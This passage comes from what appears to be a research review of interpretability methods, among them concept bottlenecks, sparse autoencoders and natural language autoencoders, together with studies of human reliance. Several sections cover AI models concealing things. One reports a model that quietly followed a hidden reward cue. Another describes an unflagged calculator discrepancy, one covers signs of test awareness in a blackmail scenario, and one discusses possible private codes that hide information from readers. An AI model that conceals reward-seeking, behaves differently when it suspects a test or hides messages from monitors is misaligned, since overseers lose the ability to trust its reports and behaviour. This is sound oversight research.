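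Wang and colleagues also want to avoid features that merely restate the question. An earlier method, the Text Bottleneck Model, identified sports news with 98.0% balanced accuracy, but one of its concepts, "mention of athlete or sports team", scored 97.2% alone. The name describes the information accurately, so this isn't leakage, but a reader who checks the concept is answering the original question again.

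| | Wang and colleagues' method | Text Bottleneck Model |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, average of ten tasks | 70.8% | 70.7% |
| Median number of features | 21.5 | 6 |
| Kappa between people, sarcasm | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Kappa between people, science and technology news | 0.68 | 0.45 |

The new features appear much easier to check, with no loss of average accuracy, but a program applies the pattern features identically every time, so they pass the language models' test automatically. In the science and technology task, kappa for five features that did require reading averaged 0.75 between the language models and only 0.39 between people. The agreement between people was slightly below the 0.45 for the older method's concepts, so the new features' advantage on this task seems to come from patterns that a program could check without a person.

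Some predictive concepts may also be hard to define in a way that people can apply. In the sarcasm task, the older method scored 70.5% with concepts such as "mock sincerity" and "subtle irony", while the new one scored 57.5%. Across all ten tasks, the best method with unnamed features averaged 79.0%.

Agreement between people doesn't rule out leakage either. Everyone would agree that both imaginary species have striped chests, but the chest value would still indicate which kind of beak each has.

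### Accuracy from the wrong concepts

Annotating concepts is expensive, so many developers now use a vision-language model, trained to match pictures with text, to score how well each concept's name fits a picture. Panousis and Marcos tested this on bird photographs with 312 annotated attributes. An attribute that was present scored higher than one that was absent only 54% to 57% of the time, barely better than chance. Yet one model built on these scores identified 83.2% of the birds, more than any model the researchers trained on annotated attributes.

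The scores evidently contain plenty of information about species, but little of it is what their names describe. The "white throat" score may help the predictor because it tends to be high for one species, whatever the colour of that bird's throat. Panousis and Marcos call a model's ability to gain accuracy this way *flexibility*.

Their models also choose which concepts to use for each photograph. They learn this choice from the species labels, with a penalty for using too many concepts, so nothing directly rewards choosing concepts that are present. To measure the result, Panousis and Marcos combine sparsity (the share of concepts left unused), precision (the share of the used concepts that are really present) and accuracy in a score called *Clarity*:

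Clarity = 3 / (1/sparsity + 1/precision + 1/accuracy).

This score is a harmonic mean, so one very low figure pulls it down. The table compares models that used the larger of two image encoders, each at the setting that gave it the highest Clarity. The average number of concepts used is calculated from the models' sparsity.

| Source of concept scores | Accuracy | Concepts used per photograph | Precision | Clarity |
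|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision-language model, most accurate | 83.2% | 51 | 15% | 0.33 |
| Vision-language model, clearest | 76.4% | 14 | 18% | 0.38 |
| Annotations, most accurate | 80.0% | 49 | 34% | 0.56 |
| Annotations, clearest | 77.5% | 11 | 54% | 0.72 |

With annotations, precision rose from 34% to 54% with a 2.5-point loss of accuracy. Without annotations, precision rose by only 3 points with a loss of almost 7 points of accuracy, so choosing fewer concepts does not replace learning what each concept looks like.

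The most accurate model would show a reader about 51 concepts per bird, of which roughly eight were present. Even for the clearest model, nearly half of the listed concepts were absent, so finding an error would do little to help a reader judge whether the answer was right.

A model can score well on the usual measure of concept accuracy without detecting any concepts. Panousis and Marcos give two example birds that have 28 and 30 of the 312 attributes, so an encoder that marked every attribute absent would be right about 90% of the time for these birds. The clearest model scored 90.2% on this measure.

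A standard concept bottleneck had the highest precision they report for birds, 65%, but identified only 62% of them. They give its Clarity as 0.63, but applying their formula to the figures they list gives 0.71, which would put it almost level with their best model.

Clarity doesn't detect every kind of leakage. The imaginary model that recognises beaks through the chest value would have perfect precision and accuracy, because every bird it marks as striped is striped. Precision also depends on the annotations, which Koh and colleagues found noisy for these birds, so some concepts counted as wrong may be right. Measuring precision also requires someone to have annotated each photograph, and developers who generate thousands of concepts automatically do so largely to avoid that work.

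## Whether descriptions of discovered features are true of the model

The designers of a concept bottleneck model pick a name such as "striped chest" and then train the model to produce a value for it. Researchers studying a large language model usually search the finished model's activations for features and name them afterwards, so each name is a guess. The name can be wrong about which inputs activate the feature. Even when it is right about the inputs, it can reveal nothing about how the feature affects the answer.

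### Rewriting an activation as a few features

A language model seems to record more features than a layer has numbers, so each number takes part in many features and rarely has a meaning of its own. A sparse autoencoder tries to pull the features apart. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, write its two steps as

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc) and x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

Here x is the activation, z is a long list of feature strengths, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x. W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are numbers learned in training, and the function σ sets most of the strengths to zero. W_dec contains one direction for each feature, and the decoder adds up these directions in proportion to their strengths. A typical training objective is to make

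‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

as small as possible. The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. The second is a penalty that discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets its size.

The toy newspaper model had the activation (0.8, −1.3, 0.1, 2.2). Suppose an autoencoder has one feature with the direction (0.4, −0.6, 0, 0.7) and another with the direction (0, 0, 0, 1). At strengths of 2 and 0.8, they add up to (0.8, −1.2, 0, 2.2), which leaves a squared error of 0.02. A third feature could remove this error, but if λ is 0.3 it would add about 0.04 to the penalty, so the total loss is lower without it.

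*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that nothing in this objective rewards features that people can understand. Many features are readable anyway, but somebody has to work out what each one records.

### Naming a feature from the texts that activate it

Researchers usually use a language model to label features. They run a large body of text through the model under study, collect the passages that activate a feature most strongly, and ask a language model what the passages have in common. They then give the resulting label to another language model, which predicts where the feature will be active in new text, and score the label by how accurate those predictions are.

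The score depends on which passages the researchers use. Imagine a feature with the following record over 100,000 passages (the numbers are invented).

| | Feature active | Feature inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Passage about a medical trial | 300 | 300 |
| Any other passage | 700 | 98,700 |

Suppose a feature activates on 1,000 of 100,000 passages. Of these, 300 describe medical trials, including the 20 with the strongest activations. The other 700 activate the feature weakly and report opinion polls and product tests. A labelling model that sees only the top 20 will label the feature "medical trials". If researchers test this label on strongly activating passages and random inactive ones, it will score almost perfectly, because only about 3 in 1,000 inactive passages describe a medical trial. But the label is wrong for 70% of the passages that activate the feature, and the feature misses half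 of the passages that describe medical trials. Scoring the label on all 100,000 passages wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would be right about 99% of them.

Someone who saw the label "medical trials" listed for an article about an opinion poll might conclude that the model had processed the article incorrectly. If the label were missing for an article about a trial, they might think the model had failed to detect the trial, although another feature could have represented it.

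Including weaker activations in the test would reveal the opinion polls. The missed trials are harder to find, because they are scattered among a huge number of inactive passages. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by generating new passages. They show a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and ask it for ten similar ones. They call the share of new passages that activate the feature its *sensitivity*. Their standard instructions to the language model don't include a label for the feature. When they tried adding automatic labels, fewer of the new passages activated the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

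They applied the method to an autoencoder with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. Most features did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer. Human judges, who did not know where the passages came from, confirmed that the new passages were suitable. They rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

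Only 6% of the readable features had a sensitivity of one half or less, which is fairly reassuring. However, Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 features they sampled. They left out features that were rarely active or that stopped responding when the passages were shortened, which they acknowledge may favour simple features. Average sensitivity also fell as autoencoders grew. One known cause is *absorption*, in which a general feature such as "maths" stays inactive whenever a more specific one such as "algebra" is active. A reader who looks only for "maths" in the list would then miss passages about algebra.

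### Whether readable features affect the answer

Even a label that perfectly predicts where a feature is active doesn't show how the feature affects the model's output. Researchers can test this by setting the feature's strength to zero and seeing how the output changes. They can also amplify the feature. This is one form of *steering*, which means changing a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations.

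Liu and Deng looked for features whose directions push the model towards a group of related words, such as "cold", "frozen" and "freezer". About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models qualified, though the share depends on thresholds the researchers chose. Removing one of these features usually changed the score of its top word far more than removing a feature of matched size that favoured no coherent group of words. A name for such a feature can therefore describe a real effect on the output. Other features may influence which earlier words the next layer attends to, and a list of topics or words would not show that.

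Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and ranked them on standard tests of readability and usefulness for steering. The two rankings agreed only weakly, with a Kendall's tau of 0.298 on a scale from −1 to 1. If two of the autoencoders were picked at random, the more readable one would also be better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% if readability made no difference.

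The association disappeared when the researchers looked only at the features that steer best, which they selected by measuring how much amplifying each feature changed the model's next-word predictions. Among these features, tau was about zero, and in some cases negative. This undermines the assumption that the features people find easiest to read matter most to the output. It doesn't show that the labels were false, because a feature can have a true label and be useless for steering.

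In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", and the model assigned "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the next word. They used a method that ranks features by how their activations vary with the model's output. Removing the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403. The researchers chose this example after seeing their results, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

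Broader tests by Guo and colleagues support this finding. They used activation patterns to predict whether removing a feature would make an answer more or less likely. For removals that had any effect, these predictions got the direction right only 17% to 35% of the time. Predictions from the gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the activation, got it right 91% to 97% of the time. Ordinary prompts vary a model's activations only in certain ways. Removing a feature may change them in a way that no prompt ever did, in which case past activations aren't enough to predict the effect.

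The features that matter to someone deciding whether to accept an answer are the ones that influenced it. A correctly labelled feature that looks out of place may not have influenced the answer, and in that case it is no reason to doubt the answer.

### From labels to paragraphs

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with prose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build it from two copies of the language model under study, which this section calls the *describer* and the *reconstructor*. The describer receives a prompt in which an activation takes the place of one word, and writes four or five short snippets about it. The reconstructor, which has only the model's earlier layers, reads the snippets and computes an activation from them. If h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one, training tries to minimise the average of

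‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The describer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the activation rebuilt from its description is closer to the original.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*:

1 − (average squared error of ĥ) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation).

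If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.50 and the reconstructions give 0.15, the fraction is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. It is 1 when the reconstruction is perfect and 0 when the description is no more useful than guessing the mean.

Training that started from unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers began with a "warm start". They had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and write down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The describer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. After this training, the fraction was about 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A second penalty kept the describer's style close to its style after the warm start.

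In the warm start, the describer learned to describe a model's internal states by imitating another model's guesses about them. This helps explain why the descriptions read so well, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it also introduces unknown biases.

Since the objective doesn't require readable text, the two models could in principle develop a private code, in which ordinary-looking phrases carry information to the reconstructor that a person can't see. To check for this, the researchers reworded descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

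### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

The prompt doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end the carrot couplet with "rabbit", so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the claim by editing the description. They replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese", and passed the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor. They added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's activation at the end of the line.

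A strong enough edit to the activation stopped the model from ending the couplet with "rabbit". In one version, the character had the hunger of "a ferocious mouse". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the other endings were odd or incoherent. Replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited description did not change Opus 4.6's rhyme, although a similar replacement worked in the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5.

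This is good evidence that something in the activation influences the rhyme and that the description contains enough information to find it. It is weaker evidence that the model planned the rhyme, because adding a "mouse" direction could make the word "mouse" more likely without any planning.

Another experiment deals with that objection. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but a line of code in its instructions indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then edited descriptions by changing "reward" to "penalty", without introducing any word for the new answer, and used the difference to steer the model. It then gave odd numbers much more often. However, the model's behaviour in this set-up was sensitive to small details, and the experiment did not seem to replicate through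 Anthropic's public interface.

### False claims and how to read around them

Descriptions often contain false statements about the text, like the invented white jacket in the couplet example. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions and compare each with the text. One description of a text about Korean historical records named a particular set of royal annals that the text did not mention.

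They found several patterns:

- Claims about the theme of a text were more often true than claims about names, quotations and other details.
- False claims were usually related to the text in some way.
- A claim was more likely to be true if it also appeared in the descriptions of activations at nearby words.
- Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one did, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual false claims reliably.

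These patterns support the researchers' advice to read for themes and repeated details, but they come entirely from claims about the text. Nobody knows whether a recurring claim about the model's reasoning is also more likely to be true. If the describer tends to attribute certain motives to models, those claims will recur too.

More training doesn't necessarily reduce false claims. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' experiments, the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while the descriptions became more informative. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that unsupported details increased as training made descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour. They think this is partly because the describer learns to rebuild a single activation, so they instead reward descriptions for distinguishing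 between whole distributions of possible activations. Across three families of models, this kept the gains in usefulness and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced the number of false claims with a set of extensions, some of which let the system use activations from several layers and positions. Performance on all of their tests improved early in training, but training for longer could worsen it on some auditing tests. A developer therefore can't assume that the version with the best reconstruction is the best one for auditing.

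### Signs that a model recognises a test

Some models write in their reasoning that they suspect a safety test, but a model might also represent a situation as a test, and behave differently because of it, without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail an engineer in one scenario and never mentioned a test, but the descriptions of its activations referred to a constructed scenario.

To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose 50 random points in each response, generated a description at each, and used a language model to classify whether the description referred to a test. They counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers classified 186 descriptions by hand, and their labels matched the language model's on 97% of them.

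Anthropic reports signs of test awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, though the model never mentioned a test in those responses. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and under 1% for real conversations that users had allowed Anthropic to use for training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also applied the method to 50 coding sessions inside the company, and it flagged two, both about designing tests.

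No one can observe directly whether a model represents its situation as a test, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect it. Besides comparing tests with real use, they tried two other changes:

- They steered the model with a direction calculated from the difference between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. Adding this direction raised the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the awareness.
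- They rewrote the prompts of 11 tests to look more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for instance, became a casual request from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. Measured awareness was never higher after the rewriting, though some of the reductions were small enough to be due to chance.

The percentages mean little because they depend on the number of points sampled. If one description in 200 mentioned a test for no good reason, and such errors were independent, sampling 50 points per response would flag 22% of responses, since 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ = 0.22. The rate in real conversations was below 1% per response, which suggests that false alarms are much rarer, at no more than about one in 5,000 descriptions, at least for that kind of text.

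Sampling 50 points can also miss a model's awareness that it is being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the model mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. Even descriptions of activations next to the words expressing its suspicion did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare tests or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test. A low figure doesn't prove that the model did not suspect a test.

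The comparisons show that the measure responds to something that differs between tests and real use. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that this could be the artificiality of the prompt or the format of a benchmark rather than a belief about being tested. Either would also change when someone rewrites the prompt to sound natural. Format is a weaker explanation for the steering experiment, because the wording of the tests stayed the same. But the steering direction came from a prompt about testing, so it might make the topic of tests more prominent without changing anything that should be called a belief.

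### Whether a good reconstruction makes a description true

The same paper makes a more general objection to natural language autoencoders. Suppose a state is described as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as representing the model's decision to soften bad news. The list of words identifies the state, and the claim about softening bad news explains what it does. If the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from the list alone, the explanation can be false without lowering the score. Replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would change the score only as far as the new wording changed the rebuilt activation.

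*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a direct test. The researchers took accurate descriptions and falsified one claim in each, keeping the text fluent. They checked how often each version identified the right activation from a set of 40. The accurate descriptions succeeded 95.0% of the time and the falsified ones 94.9%, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Falsifying a claim increased the reconstruction's angular error by only 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of a different activation increased it by 23.86 degrees.

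A false claim changed the reconstruction but barely affected the score, because reconstructions are never exact and the change was almost at right angles to the existing error. In the same way, someone who stands ten metres from a target and steps one metre to the side is then only 10.05 metres away.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) tested descriptions from a publicly released natural language autoencoder by replacing 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives. The reconstructed activations were good overall, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only about 2% of the claims noticeably affected them. The test probably misses many claims that matter, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The true share could therefore be several times higher, though that would still be small.

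Dingeto found that rewording a description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The reconstruction score therefore seems to depend on the gist of the text. This is compatible with Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finding that true claims matter more to reconstruction on average, because many of their true claims were about themes. It also supports their advice to read for themes, but it means a good score doesn't show that a surprising detail is true.

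He also found that private codes can develop. In small artificial models whose activations had known contents, every run of standard training produced false wording that the reconstructor relied on. When he swapped in a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording mattered much less, while true wording kept its importance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little sign of such codes in much larger models, so his result is more a reason to keep checking for them than evidence that they are common.

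### Whose knowledge a description contains

A description can also be true without coming from the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether descriptions reveal anything that a reader couldn't get from the prompt. It covers two older methods that use a language model to interpret activations, but not natural language autoencoders. On questions such as which currency a country uses, a language model that saw only the text averaged 64% with one model family and 68% with another. The better of the two methods, which had access to the activations, averaged 64% and 61%. The questions evidently couldn't show whether a method was reading the activations.

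They then trained a model on biographies of imaginary people with invented attributes, which the describing model had never seen. Neither method recovered any of the attributes. In the reverse experiment, only the describing model had learned the biographies, so a faithful description of the other model's activations should have contained none of these facts. The methods still gave the attributes from the biographies between 12% and 50% of the time, depending on the attribute and the method, so these facts came from the describing models.

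The describer in a natural language autoencoder is a copy of the model it describes, so it begins with the same knowledge. The describer is therefore less likely to add facts the model doesn't know, but readers will find it harder to tell which copy a fact came from. If a description correctly links a name to a country, the activation may have contained that link, or it may have contained only the name and the describer added the country. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the describer could draw inferences that go beyond the activation. They also acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably do well on their tests of informativeness, which they use mainly to compare versions of the method.

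Researchers can instead check a description with a *probe*, a simple model trained to read one fact from an activation. If a probe can recover a fact reliably, researchers call the fact *decodable*. Dingeto trained a small language model so that chosen facts, such as whether certain words had appeared in the preceding text, would stay decodable. Given a randomly chosen true claim about these words and a randomly chosen false one, a new probe scored the true claim higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe on a model without this training.

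The training has to happen while the model is learning, and it helps only with facts chosen in advance. For words outside the chosen set, the probe did no better than on the ordinary model. Even the chosen facts appeared only partly in the descriptions, so the probe was the better source. A fact can also be decodable without affecting the answer. When Dingeto altered the activations that held the chosen facts, the model's behaviour barely changed.

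### Corroborating a description by other means

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic use descriptions to form hypotheses, which they test with other methods. They don't claim that reconstruction proves a description true. For example, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. The descriptions suggested that it represented one user as a Russian speaker well before it began to answer in Russian. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer. They later found matching examples in the training data, which they could check without trusting the descriptions.

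In another case, a user asked the model to do a sum with a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. According to the descriptions, the model had computed 491 before it used the calculator. An *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, supported this account.

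The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers interpreted this as the model registering a mismatch, not planning to deceive. They may well be right, but the attribution graph confirmed only where the number came from, not what "deception" referred to. A reader with different expectations could have taken the same description as evidence that the model was dishonest.

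*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that this kind of corroboration works for ordinary behaviour but argues that it is missing where developers most need it. Nobody has an independent record of a deployed model's hidden aims or unspoken beliefs about being tested. Researchers can plant a hidden aim in a model and test whether descriptions help an auditor find it, as a later section explains, but a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident in training.

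The paper proposes separating the parts of a description that identify a state from the parts that explain it, and marking every explanation as a hypothesis until it passes a test on the model's behaviour. It also recommends that developers publish the rate of false claims about the text, as a minimum estimate of how often claims about the model's reasoning are wrong. It suggests a test that takes fairly little effort, in which a researcher edits only the explanatory clause and uses the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the reconstruction score is not evidence for the clause. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether its behaviour changes as the clause implies.

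Such a test is informative only if a rival explanation predicts a different result. In the odd-number experiment, the model might have represented a belief about rewards or an instruction to prefer even numbers, and either would explain why the edit changed its answers. The claim about softening bad news is easier to test. If it is true, suppressing the state should make the model blunter when it delivers bad news, even in replies that never use the word "sorry", whereas those replies should stay much the same if the state only tracks apologetic vocabulary.

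## Whether people who inspect concepts and examples rely on a model more appropriately

A description could pass tests like these and still make no difference to its reader, who might miss an error in it, or notice the error and accept the model's answer anyway. To find out whether it makes a difference, researchers have to show people a model's concepts or examples and record what they decide. Few have done this with concept bottleneck models, although the argument for those models depends on the result.

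### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues ran two online experiments. In the first, 363 people decided whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people looked at photographs of birds and decided whether each was a Le Conte's sparrow or a Savannah sparrow. Everyone judged ten items, of which the model got eight right and two wrong. Participants received one of four levels of support:

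- no help
- the model's answer only
- the answer with six fixed concepts, each in a box that was blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't
- the answer with six adjustable concepts, which people could click to switch on or off and see whether the answer changed

People who saw concepts began by reading what each one meant and which answer it supported. Everyone who worked with a model was told it could make mistakes, and nobody learned whether their own answers were right. The five most accurate people in each group won £5.

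These conditions favoured inspection. Six concepts are quick to check, and the researchers chose photographs that showed every relevant part of the bird. They also removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because people can sometimes identify a fraud from the address without using the concepts. The email concepts, such as "operational tone" and "problem alert", were more open to interpretation than the bird concepts. When two of the researchers labelled the concepts separately, they agreed on 90% of the bird labels and 74% of the email labels.

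The table gives the share of items that people classified correctly. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the rows above them, and rounding could make them wrong by nearly five percentage points.

| | No help | Answer only | Fixed concepts | Adjustable concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails, all | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Birds, all | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |
| Birds, model right | 74% | 85% | 90% | 89% |
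| Birds, model wrong | about 69% | about 55% | about 50% | 60% |

No group with concepts was significantly more accurate overall than the group that saw only the model's answer in either experiment. For the birds, the differences among these three groups were small enough to be due to chance. Bogani and colleagues still present the bird results as an advantage of concepts, because both concept groups did significantly better than people without help, while the answer-only group did not. Someone who accepted all of the model's answers would have scored 80%, and even the best groups scored only about three points higher.

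### Rejecting wrong answers about emails

There were only two possible answers, so a person's accuracy on the items the model got wrong is the share of its wrong answers they rejected. For the emails, this was 55% with the answer only and 68% with fixed concepts (p = .047), so overreliance fell from 45% to 32%. The overall figures imply that both groups followed about 87% of the model's right answers, so people with concepts weren't simply rejecting more answers of both kinds, which fits what the case for inspection predicts.

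People without any help did about as well on these emails as people with fixed concepts, so the concepts may have kept wrong answers from misleading people rather than helped them see something they would have missed alone. The result is also fragile because it rests on fewer than 200 answers per group, covering only six emails. People with adjustable concepts saw the same boxes but were not significantly better than the answer-only group at rejecting wrong answers.

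Changing the concepts didn't help with emails either. People were right about 82% of the emails for which they changed a concept and 83% of those for which they didn't. Bogani and colleagues suggest that the concepts were too vague and that people already felt confident about a familiar task.

Another possible reason is that correcting the model's concepts barely improved its accuracy. Its predictor classified 92.3% of the emails correctly when it used the concepts the model had detected, and 93% when the researchers gave it the annotated concepts instead. If correcting every concept makes so little difference, spotting a wrong one can't help people much in deciding which answers to doubt.

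For the birds, the annotated concepts raised the model's accuracy from 81.4% to 100%. Every bird of a species has the same annotations in this dataset, so the full set identifies the species. Still, people who corrected the bird concepts had much more room to improve the model's accuracy.

### Accepting right answers about birds

In the bird experiment, the significant gains came on birds the model got right, where all three groups with a model did better than people without help. On the birds the model got wrong, all three seem to have done worse, though these differences were not significant (p = .101 for the answer only and p = .058 for fixed concepts).

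Fixed concepts may have worked like the heat maps that Senoner and colleagues gave radiologists, which made people follow more of the model's answers, right or wrong. People with adjustable concepts followed slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones than the answer-only group, but neither difference was significant.

The experiment could have missed a useful effect in cases where the model was wrong. Each group gave only about 170 answers about birds that the model got wrong, so two groups would have to differ by roughly 15 points for the difference to be significant after allowing for the researchers' 12 comparisons. The researchers could detect smaller differences for birds that the model got right, because they had four times as many answers.

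The people without help may also have been unusually careful. Bogani and colleagues excluded 38% of participants in the bird experiment, mostly for failing attention checks, and 130 of the 196 who failed were in the group without help. If those who remained in that group were more attentive than people in the other groups, the model's help would look less valuable than it was.

### The people who changed the concepts

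People who could adjust the concepts evidently recognised many errors. In the bird task, they changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the right ones. In the email task, they changed 22% and 9%. About a third of each group never changed anything, and the rest of the bird group changed about half of the wrong concepts. The instructions asked people to correct the concepts even when they agreed with the answer, so they probably either missed the remaining errors or didn't think them worth correcting.

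When the researchers excluded the 30 of 86 people who never changed a bird concept, the adjustable group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, significantly higher than the answer-only group's 79% (p = .049). But after this exclusion, the two groups were no longer formed at random. The excluded people may have been less engaged, and the answer-only group probably contained similar people, whom the researchers could not identify because no one in that group could change concepts.

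A rough calculation suggests that accounting for this might narrow the gap from seven points to six. The figures imply that the 30 people who never changed a concept identified 77% of the birds correctly. If the same share of the answer-only group would also have ignored the boxes, and those people also scored 77%, the rest of that group would have averaged about 80%.

Self-selection might therefore explain little of the difference. But the calculation assumes that concepts had no effect on people who never clicked them. It also relies on the original comparison of 83% with 79%, which was far from significant (p = .637), so the six points are just as uncertain.

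Bogani and colleagues acknowledge the problem of self-selection but doubt that it explains everything, because excluding the same kind of people made no comparable difference for the emails. Their argument is reasonable, but engaged people may gain more from looking closely at an unfamiliar bird than at a familiar kind of email.

Leaving out the inactive people raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on birds the model got wrong, and from 89% to 91% on birds it got right. The paper also attributes the improvement mainly to the birds the model got wrong, but there were four times as many birds it got right, and these contributed more to the overall rise (about 1.6 points against 1). The active people did significantly better than the answer-only group only on birds the model got right (p = .031).

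Comparing people's answers from one bird to the next gives better evidence that changing concepts helps. People answered correctly for 88% of the birds for which they changed a concept and 79% of the others. The analysis accounted for differences between people and between photographs, so motivation alone is a less convincing explanation. But someone who already recognises a bird may find it easier to see which concepts are wrong.

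An exploratory analysis suggests why correcting concepts might be better than only reading them. When the model identified a bird correctly, people who could only read the concepts seemed more likely to reject its answer if more of the concepts were wrong. People who could correct the concepts showed no such tendency, perhaps because they could fix a concept and see that the answer stayed the same. The difference between the groups was significant (p = .042), but neither group's trend was significant by itself, and no answer came with more than two wrong concepts.

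The questionnaires showed no overall difference in trust. However, people who had changed concepts were less inclined than the answer-only group to agree that the system could do the task better than a novice. Agreeing would have been more accurate, because the model got 80% of the items right, while people without help got 76% of the emails and 73% of the birds right.

### Clinicians who agree with a model

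Professionals have more knowledge to check concepts against. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) asked 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise to diagnose skin conditions in ten photographs, each showing either melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. As a second opinion, the clinicians saw the diagnosis from a concept bottleneck model, which was correct for 70% of the photographs. They also saw the model's 22 concepts, such as "plaque" and "scale", and could change each one with a slider.

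The clinicians changed at least one concept in 32 of the 120 cases. They agreed with the model's first answer in 66% of those cases and in 82% of the other 88. Furby and colleagues compare these rates with the model's accuracy of 70% and conclude that changing concepts helped calibrate trust, and that clinicians who left the concepts alone trusted the model too much.

Clinicians can agree with a model as often as it is right and still have poorly calibrated trust, because they may follow its wrong answers and reject right ones. The 70% figure also covers all the photographs, whereas clinicians may have changed concepts mainly when the model seemed wrong. The model was right in 84 of the 120 cases. If it was right in 72 of the 88 where they left the concepts alone (82%, the same rate at which they agreed with it), then it was right in only 12 of the 32 where they changed something (38%). Agreeing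 with it in 66% of those 32 cases would be too often. On these assumptions, the clinicians trusted the model too much when they intervened, which is the opposite of the published conclusion.

The seven clinicians who changed a concept at some point were about as accurate (78.6% on average) as the five who never did (78.0%). Across all 12, the averages imply that they agreed with roughly 90% of the model's right answers and half of its wrong ones. These two rates are more informative about reliance than overall agreement is. But every clinician saw the model's answer and concepts, so nobody knows how accurate they would have been alone or with only the answer. They may often have reached the same diagnosis as the model without relying on it.

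### Blackjack with an accurate model and a weaker one

Furby and colleagues also had 104 people, mostly university staff and students, play 15 games of blackjack. A model suggested moves from the second game onwards. Its concepts were things like the total value of the player's cards and the dealer's first card, so players could check them by looking at the table.

Half of the players used a model that chose the right move 98.9% of the time in testing. The other half used one that was right 81.3% of the time. The researchers weakened this model by training it on packs whose aces and sevens had a different design from the ones in the game. It sometimes misread cards that the player could see clearly.

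The table shows how often players chose the best move. They did so 74.4% of the time without a model in the first game. Some groups also saw heat maps, which the table leaves out.

| | Accurate model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested move only | 84.6% | 78.1% |
| Move and fixed concepts | 91.0% | 81.4% |
| Adjustable concepts, not used | 86.6% | 75.7% |
| Adjustable concepts, used | 83.8% | 84.3% |

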